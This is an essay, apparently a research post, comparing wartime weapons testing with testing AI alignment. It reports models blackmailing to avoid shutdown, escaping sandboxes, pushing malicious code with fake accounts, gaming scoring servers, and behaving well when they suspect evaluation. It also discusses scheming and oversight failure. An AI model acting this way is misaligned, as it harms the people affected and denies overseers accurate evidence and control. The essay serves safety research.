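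Combat exposed the torpedo's faults almost immediately. On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, the last four from a textbook position, and all missed. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) recounts how the Bureau of Ordnance first blamed submarine captains, some of whom lost their commands. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $8 million, before Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his crews test-fire some through nets in the summer of 1942. On August 1, the Navy officially told its forces that the torpedo ran ten feet too deep.

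That solved only the first problem. Each fault had helped to hide the next.

| Fault | What hid it | What exposed it | What the Navy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | A recorder with the same error | Firing through nets | Told crews to allow for the error, August 1942 |
| Magnetic exploder went off early | Torpedoes passed too far under ships to set it off | Captains' reports and intercepted Japanese messages | Told Pacific Fleet submarines to switch it off, mid-1943 |
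| Contact exploder failed, especially on square hits | Deep running and early explosions | Duds in combat, then shots at cliffs and drops onto steel plates | Fitted a lighter firing pin and a stronger spring, from late 1943 |

The bureau had reasons beyond stubbornness to doubt that its torpedoes were faulty. A torpedo that exploded 50 feet short of a ship could look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners estimated that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's analysis of combat reports gave no more than 2 percent. With the same equipment, some captains hit with over 60 percent of their shots and others with under 10 percent, which made human error a plausible explanation. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor itself reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots.

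Captains made the record even less reliable. Cox writes that some disabled the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, submariners claimed 211 ships in 1942, but postwar analysis of Japanese records cut the number to 109.

Lockwood, a commander willing to run his own tests, broke the deadlock. He had read intercepts in which the Japanese described early explosions, and he got permission to switch off the magnetic exploder. Then, in July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a huge tanker. Only the first two salvos produced explosions, and the captain brought his last torpedo home for examination. It was in good condition, so Lockwood's men fired others at a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. They found that a square hit, which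 captains had trained to make, could jam the firing pin. According to the historian Clay Blair, quoted by Defense Media Network, it took 21 months from the United States' entry into the war to isolate all three faults.

The naval command's denial seems to have been avoidable, though *Damn the torpedoes*, a history of the affair, argues that it was inevitable, drawing on sociologists who study how people come to accept scientific claims. The Japanese navy, which also had limited means, fired live torpedoes at real target ships before the war, and its torpedoes worked. A physicist had warned the American bureau in 1939.

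### Does feedback explain the successes?

The bombers and torpedoes give some support to the view that fast feedback explains wartime success. The same governments that produced good radar in months tolerated bad torpedoes and very poor navigation for far longer, despite the urgency of war and plenty of able people. A comparison within the Bureau of Ordnance also supports this view. The bureau was involved with both the torpedo exploder and the proximity fuze, which used radio waves to explode a shell near an aircraft. The Naval Submarine League reports that the bureau required the fuze to succeed in half of its trials before going into production. Gross and Sampat count the fuze among OSRD's most important military contributions. The two devices also differed in other ways, and OSRD's scientists developed the fuze while the bureau's own torpedo station developed the exploder.

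*Sargo*'s captain knew within minutes that something was wrong with his torpedoes, but the bureau took seven months to accept the depth problem. Crews could then correct it simply by setting their torpedoes ten feet shallower. For the bombers, good photographs came late, and after the RAF accepted what they showed, it still lacked the equipment to navigate accurately at night.

A better-organized surge could avoid some of this. Its leaders could assign testing to people other than the designers and make it safe to report failures. The bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, eventually ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. AI developers could adopt a similar rule, though they would have to know which conditions to test in.

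Even so, the Navy could find a torpedo's true depth by firing it through a net and checking where the hole was. A few shots could reveal the error, but the bureau took most of a year of war to accept it. Alignment researchers have no obvious equivalent of the net, and their instruments may share the errors of what they are measuring. For example, if they use one AI model to judge another with similar training, the two could agree because they share an error, as the torpedo and its recorder did.

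### A bomb without a full test

The feedback explanation fits the atomic bomb much less well, because the untested uranium bomb worked the first time. A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* cites this as a sign of how solid the theory was.

The bomb code-named Little Boy was essentially a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. The theory behind it was solid, and *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020) explains that the scientists had also rigorously tested every component. They could test the gun with ordinary metal and separately study how uranium sustains a chain reaction.

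The crucial evidence came from the Dragon experiments, in which physicists dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a nearly critical assembly. For a fraction of a second, together they sustained the kind of fast chain reaction a bomb needs, but the slug fell out before the reaction could run away. This was dangerous, but it let the physicists briefly observe the central process of the bomb without destroying the uranium.

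Component tests could replace a full trial because the theory predicted how the components would behave together. If the gun brought the pieces together fast enough, and the combined mass was large enough, neutrons would start an explosive chain reaction. The Mark 14's designers also tested components, but they did not understand well enough how the components interacted. In the late 1930s they strengthened the spring in the contact exploder, and this worked until they made the torpedo faster. The higher speed increased the force of impact, and the spring was no longer strong enough.

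Carr's claim that Little Boy's success was a mathematical certainty probably reflects some hindsight. The National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons* says more cautiously that field tests of the uranium prototype eased doubts about the design. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* mentions both the scientists' confidence and a practical reason not to test, which was that they had no enriched uranium to spare. That shortage would have made a full test unattractive even if the scientists had been less sure.

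The plutonium bomb, Fat Man, was harder to predict. Explosives around a plutonium sphere had to squeeze it evenly from all sides until it became dense enough for a chain reaction. A small unevenness could ruin this implosion. Los Alamos ran hundreds of partial experiments on it. In one series, physicists put a strongly radioactive source inside a sphere of ordinary metal and set off explosives around it. As the metal became denser, it blocked more of the radiation, so detectors outside could measure the compression. Each shot produced results quickly and used no plutonium.

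Those experiments left enough doubt to justify a full trial. According to Atomic Archive's *Designs of Two Bombs*, the scientists held the Trinity test because they were not completely confident in the design. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, wrote that nobody wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory. A failure there would have lost the element of surprise and might have handed the Japanese a large amount of plutonium, whereas the project could have studied a failure in the New Mexico desert and tried again, though it would have been expensive.

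Theory also helped the scientists interpret misleading test results. Two days before Trinity, a trial of the explosives without plutonium seemed to show that the implosion would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, checked the measurement and found that even a perfect implosion would have given the same readings. With weaker theory, the project might have delayed the test or changed a design that worked.

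The atomic bomb project weakens the claim that a project needs fast feedback on the finished product. Good theory can replace much of that feedback if researchers can test the parts and know how they combine. The bomb's physicists had such a theory, thanks largely to prewar nuclear physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for inferring a whole model's aims from tests of its parts. Alignment researchers may therefore need more feedback than the bomb builders did, and they seem to have a harder time getting it.

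### When the enemy reacts

Wartime scientists constantly had to deal with an enemy that, unlike uranium, might change its behavior because someone was studying it. The Germans recovered a Gee set from a crashed bomber, tested it, and later jammed the system. The Japanese may have altered the magnetism of their ships to defeat the American magnetic torpedo exploder, although *Torpedoes* calls the evidence inconclusive. Fear of countermeasures had led the Bureau of Ordnance to hide the exploder from its own fleet for years, even though Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders. This secrecy kept the people most likely to find the exploder's faults from using it.

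The best-known case of adaptation is Bletchley Park's loss of access to U-boat Enigma messages. On February 1, 1942, German submarines in the Atlantic began using a version of the machine with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of settings to search by 26. Bletchley Park could read almost none of their traffic for the next ten months. The codebreakers began reading it again that December with the help of documents taken from a sinking U-boat by British sailors, two of whom died in the effort.

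This was a disaster for the codebreakers, but they knew at once that they could no longer read the messages. The Germans had made the correct key harder to find, but the codebreakers could still tell when they had found it.

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes or suspects a test, may behave well during the test and differently afterward, and the researchers would see only the good result. A wartime parallel is the British deception over the V-1 flying bombs in 1944. German agents in London were supposed to report where the bombs landed so that the launch crews could correct their aim. Britain controlled those agents and had them send misleading reports that encouraged the Germans to shorten the range, so that more bombs would fall short of central London. The launch crews got prompt, plausible feedback, and acting on it made their aim worse.

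AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions and examine its internal workings. The German commanders launching V-1s could do neither with their spies. They could, however, have checked the spies' reports against a photograph of London, which would have shown the craters regardless of what the spies said.

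## Why is it hard to test whether an AI system is aligned?

Alignment researchers have nothing like that photograph of London. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains the consequences.

Their subject is a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to check the next. They argue that this could end in catastrophe even if no agent sabotages the work. Most of their argument applies just as well to human researchers, including the recruits in an AI safety surge. It runs roughly like this:

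1. Before developers deploy a new system, they need to estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. The estimate has to be accurate, and the probability has to be low.
2. They can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models.
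3. Working out what the proxies imply about the system is a task without clear standards of success, and human judgment on it is systematically flawed.
4. The estimate will therefore contain errors that nobody notices.
5. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use would expose those errors. In alignment, an estimate that is too optimistic could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
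6. Researchers therefore need to make these judgments well the first time.

It is hard to dispute that nobody should give a possibly dangerous system real power as an experiment. The claim about human judgment needs more support, and Bowkis and colleagues draw on the history of science to support it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether. They gave up this idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This shows that a whole field of able people can share a mistake, though it doesn't show that alignment researchers are making one. Correcting a mistake can also be slow. Eighteen years passed between the experiment and the theory, while an emergency project might have two or three years.

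Physics recovered because physicists could test their hypotheses. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with much confidence. They think it works even less well in alignment because the decisive test may be a disaster.

A surge could hire more reviewers and go with the majority, which would help if their mistakes were random. But the errors are systematic, and if all the reviewers have the same blind spot, adding more of them only makes everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

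### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria, so experts agree on whether someone has done it properly. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Bowkis and colleagues take this distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike and treat it as a spectrum.

Many fuzzy tasks, meaning those where it is hard to write a rule for the right answer, are still easy to check. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because people's judgments about them are wrong in consistent ways. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is probably one of these.

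Researchers who make models more capable mostly avoid this problem because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, much as the Rad Lab's physicists tested and adjusted their radar sets. Someone working on alignment can score a model on a test of honesty just as quickly, but the score is only a proxy for how honest the model is.

Even jobs that look routine contain fuzzy decisions. In red teaming, where researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, someone has to choose which behaviors to look for, design situations that might elicit them and interpret what the model did. Small mistakes can spoil the result. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that saves its evaluation in a file called "scheming_test.py," which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A person would be less likely to make that mistake, and someone checking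 the agent's work might not think to look for it.

Recruits in a surge could probably help with some alignment research quickly. A physicist who programs well might be running useful experiments within weeks. But someone has to interpret the results, and that job grows with the number of experiments. Much of it would fall to the few experienced researchers, who would also have to train the newcomers.

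### How much are five tests worth?

No single test settles whether a model is aligned, so developers combine the results of many. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can combine the results incorrectly even when each one is correct.

Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent (about one in 3,000). If the errors are fully correlated, the tests all miss it together, and the chance is still 20 percent. When all five miss it, the developers see the same five passes in either case.

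Real tests presumably fall between having fully independent errors and fully shared ones, but even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of running several tests. Suppose each test alone still misses 20 percent of the time, but there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes every test miss, and the rest of each test's errors are independent.

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss: independent errors | 5% chance of a shared flaw | Fully correlated errors |
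|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5% | 20% |

The last five tests are nearly worthless if there is a shared flaw, because the chance of missing the model can't fall below 5 percent however many tests the developers add. Suppose an aligned model always passes, and the developers start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the model is misaligned. After five passes, the probability of misalignment is about 1 in 28,000 if the tests' errors are independent, 1 in 180 if the tests might share a flaw, and 1 in 46 if their errors are fully correlated.

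Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers fail. This correlation between results can also appear suddenly. A new model might learn to influence its own training, which would undermine every earlier result that assumed models couldn't.

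Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* attempts to combine evidence of this kind. It concludes that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this conclusion on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If it is, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence than it seems. The experience with earlier models probably is too, since some of it must come from similar tests.

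Anthropic may well have allowed for this, but there is no formula for how much to allow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models' safety documents at length, tentatively accepts the company's later judgment that the risk of misalignment from Claude Mythos 5.2 is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls such judgments "a function of vibes," though he adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

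A surge could help with correlated errors, because researchers trained in cryptography, physics and psychology might make different assumptions and so design tests with different weaknesses. This is one of the better arguments for bringing in outsiders. But a crash project would probably put all its recruits through the same short course and have them use the same tools, which would remove much of this benefit. Even if thousands of recruits produced a large number of tests, those tests could all share the same flaw.

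### When training resembles the test

Anthropic has published an unusually clear example of a proxy that diverged from what it was supposed to measure. The company had found that some of its models behaved badly in certain fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaging a competing AI's research.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. Misbehavior on the tests fell from 22 percent to only 15 percent. When they replaced the examples with ones in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

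Training on situations close to the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Without those audits, the problem would have looked solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Training on artificial dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

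They had more success with training that looked nothing like the tests. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, whereas in the tests the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit.

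This is encouraging because it shows that researchers can catch a misleading measure and find a better method. Keeping a second measure out of the training made this possible. But an audit is another proxy, unlike the Navy's nets. Anthropic describes its own auditing tools as "only proxies for real-world misalignment." The temptation to train toward the test would be greatest in an emergency, when a project has a deadline and a required score.

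### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a well-known earlier version of Bowkis and colleagues' worry about iteration in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argues that people must align an AI correctly on the "first critical try." He expects the first misaligned system they run at a dangerous level of intelligence to kill everyone, so they can't learn from the failure.

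Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, so the argument does not depend on alignment being impossible. He compares the problem to the design of neural networks, where researchers spent decades using the sigmoid, a complicated function that worked poorly in networks with many layers. The replacement that eventually became popular, ReLU, simply outputs the larger of its input and zero. Yudkowsky expects that alignment also has simple, sturdy solutions, but that researchers will make the critical attempt before finding them.

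People can make many attempts that aren't critical by working with weaker systems. The forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* therefore pairs that problem with another point from Yudkowsky's list. Developers do alignment training in safe conditions, but the results have to carry over to dangerous conditions, which may be very different. If they carried over reliably, the first critical try would be much less frightening.

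The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that an attempt can be critical without being likely to fail. For example, if a small, novel experiment next to a supervolcano set off an eruption that wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, but there may be excellent reasons to think the experiment won't do that. "Critical" describes only how bad a failure would be, so showing that the danger is serious also requires arguing that failure is reasonably likely. One reason to think it is likely is that alignment researchers have no theory like the one behind the untested uranium bomb.

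Even a low chance of failure adds up over many critical tries, and each new, more capable system could be one. If ten generations each carry an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 18 percent. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation helps provide the evidence about the next, so the risks aren't independent and an early mistake could be passed on.

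John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people will probably survive if they can make AI safe the way engineers usually work, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He concludes that in most futures where AI kills everyone, this process fails. AI capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to respond, or a deceptive system might behave well until it no longer had to. People can also cause the failure themselves. If they train an AI by rewarding behavior that looks good to them, they may end up with one whose problems they can't see.

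Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the futures in which iteration fails. This is advice about where extra effort matters most, so it could be right even if those futures are unlikely. The essay gives much less support to the claim that iteration probably will fail, though people sometimes read it as an argument for that claim.

Recruits become useful quickly when they can try things and see the results, so a surge would work best in futures where that is possible. Wentworth thinks extra help matters least in those futures, which is a problem for the idea of a surge.

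### Are today's failures visible enough to fix?

The best reply is that AI developers don't have this problem yet. When today's models misbehave, people notice, and the next model is better. Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. They say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Companies also look for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels that people use to monitor AI.

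Anthropic tested whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, by deliberately weakening one and checking whether the models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This twelvefold improvement took a few months, much less than the 21 months the Navy took to fix the Mark 14 torpedo.

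Mythos 5 had also misbehaved outside its developer's own tests. In July 2026, AISI gave it a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The run caused no real-world harm.

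In its alignment assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had found the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioral tests, slightly behind another model and ahead of all its other predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after AISI's report and other incidents. The earlier overall safety judgment was a little too optimistic, but people discovered this and corrected it before anything terrible happened.

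Developers don't always discover misbehavior quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the exercises incorrectly. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That search was far more thorough than anything the Royal Air Force could do with its 13 night cameras, but a search of this kind can only find misbehavior that has already happened and that the searchers know how to recognize.

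The reply therefore works well for failures that are visible and survivable. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky or Wentworth, who worry about failures that are neither, and it assumes that future failures will be as easy to see as present ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's testing that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

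### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes the twelvefold drop hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 might leave its sandbox less often because training made it better aligned, or because it more often detects that it is being tested.

Suppose a model never goes outside the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so 39 percent of the time, the same rate as Mythos 5. Its overall rate would fall to about 3.1 percent if it suspected a test in 92 percent of scenarios. The actual figure may be that high. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. So suspicion could in principle explain the entire drop, in which case the model would behave as badly as its predecessor whenever it didn't suspect a test.

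But a model can consider the possibility of a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored above the threshold in 43 percent of transcripts. If the same share applied to the sandbox scenarios, perfect behavior in those cases would have lowered the rate only from 39 percent to about 22 percent, and something else would have to explain the rest.

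Other models' results also suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. Claude Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3 percent of scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although it passed the threshold for evaluation awareness less often, in 36 percent of transcripts. Mythos 5 also showed significant evaluation awareness but still misbehaved. But these figures all come from different sets of tests, so we can't use them to work out how much of the drop is due to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, with one crediting training and the other awareness of being evaluated.

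Developers can't safely assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In the July incident, suspicion may have made things worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nobody real was involved. They found similar results in models from other companies.

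Researchers could learn more by running the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test and comparing the results. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes little or nothing on how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior. Measuring this would help a lot, and it looks like work that new recruits could do. But it would require scenarios that the model believes are real, and these get harder to build as models get better at spotting fakes. Even though AISI's July exercise included the real internet and real people, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but less realistic.

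## What happens when an alignment problem can be scored?

Researchers can sometimes set up an alignment problem whose answer they already know. They hide the answer from whoever is working on the problem and use it to score each attempt automatically. Researchers at Anthropic call such a problem outcome-gradable. Much like the Rad Lab's plane over Boston, the hidden answer gives researchers something known to check each attempt against. If that kind of feedback made wartime recruits productive so quickly, new workers on an outcome-gradable problem should get results quickly too.

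Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 that come close to testing this, except that the new workers were AI agents.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment used a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had devised at OpenAI. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate their behavior, which works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. They could not do that reliably for a superhuman model that had just written a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues wanted to study this situation before such models existed, so they put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in the place of the superhuman model. This is weak-to-strong supervision, and it works as follows:

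1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to some task. It becomes the teacher, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The teacher labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. The accuracy of this student is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, roughly the best the larger model can do.

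The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right and the strong ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, because it may already have learned a lot about the task and flawed labels can be enough to elicit that ability. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, they typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. They recovered nearly 80 percent when they also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers. The method worked much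 less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

Researchers can calculate PGR only if they have the correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that only a superhuman model can do. Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiments may make the problem artificially easy. Their strong models had learned from text written by people, who are already good at these tasks, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. A future model may also be so good at predicting people that it learns to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes.

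### The April experiment

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared their findings on a forum. The agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Because both models were small, a training run took less than two hours.

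After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were at 60 percent and the ceiling at 80 percent, as in the example above, the two people would have raised the student to 64.6 percent and the agents would have raised it to 79.4 percent.

This is very fast progress, but it is a poor measure of how agents compare with people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

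The agents' methods worked less well outside the original experiment. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the study gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it poorly, so the failure is weak evidence that the methods can't work at scale, though it is the only attempt they report on a production model.

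The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work, which would have removed most of the feedback that made them fast.

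Radar was harder to cheat at. If an operator had learned the airport's timetable and announced each plane on schedule, the Army would have noticed as soon as it used the set somewhere else. Alignment researchers can run a similar check by testing a method on new data, as Wen and colleagues did and recommend.

### The August experiment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved closer to developers' actual work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already knew how to test for, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training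 per attempt.

The score resembles PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, while one that closes 80 percent on two and nothing on the third scores zero.

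Chen and colleagues checked in several ways whether the agents' methods worked only on the benchmarks. They hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also ran audits in which one AI model improvised conversations to draw out the misbehavior, and the agents' methods improved the results for almost every failure. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much better evidence than a single rising score, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the main audits and may have missed the same things in each role.

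For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours and had already written a paper on at least one of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even if 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would tend to make the top score more than two and a half standard deviations too high.

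For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to how well they did. So much of the agents' advantage over humans probably came from repeated feedback, as the wartime comparison would predict.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the August results:

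- The check on general ability could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.
- Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score.
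- Harder failures may show up only after days of work by the model, and then each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. This result is more encouraging than the April attempt on a production model, but the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten known failures.

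### Who designs the measure?

Jan Leike, who worked on the April study, thinks much of alignment research can be scored. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists areas where he believes this has already been done. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong supervision and related problems, automated audits measure the alignment of production models, and automated attacks measure how well developers can control an untrustworthy model. For other areas, he suggests writing a detailed grading scheme, letting agents optimize for it, and tightening it when they find loopholes.

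If Leike is right, organizers of a surge could turn much of alignment into problems on which newcomers get quick feedback. He also thinks developers can leave the work of aligning a superintelligence to an AI system, provided they trust it and it is as good at alignment research as they are. People can still read and understand the work of a system at that level.

But people still have to decide how fixes are scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides" whether a fix works, but people chose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behavior in question. They also found that agents optimizing for a single benchmark produced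 methods that did not generalize, so choosing several different ones mattered a great deal.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He expects AI to help people brainstorm such questions, but he doesn't expect it to be able to judge within 18 months whether a question captures the original worry. He concludes that the field should stop funding capacity to carry out experiments. That capacity is most of what a surge of newcomers would supply at first.

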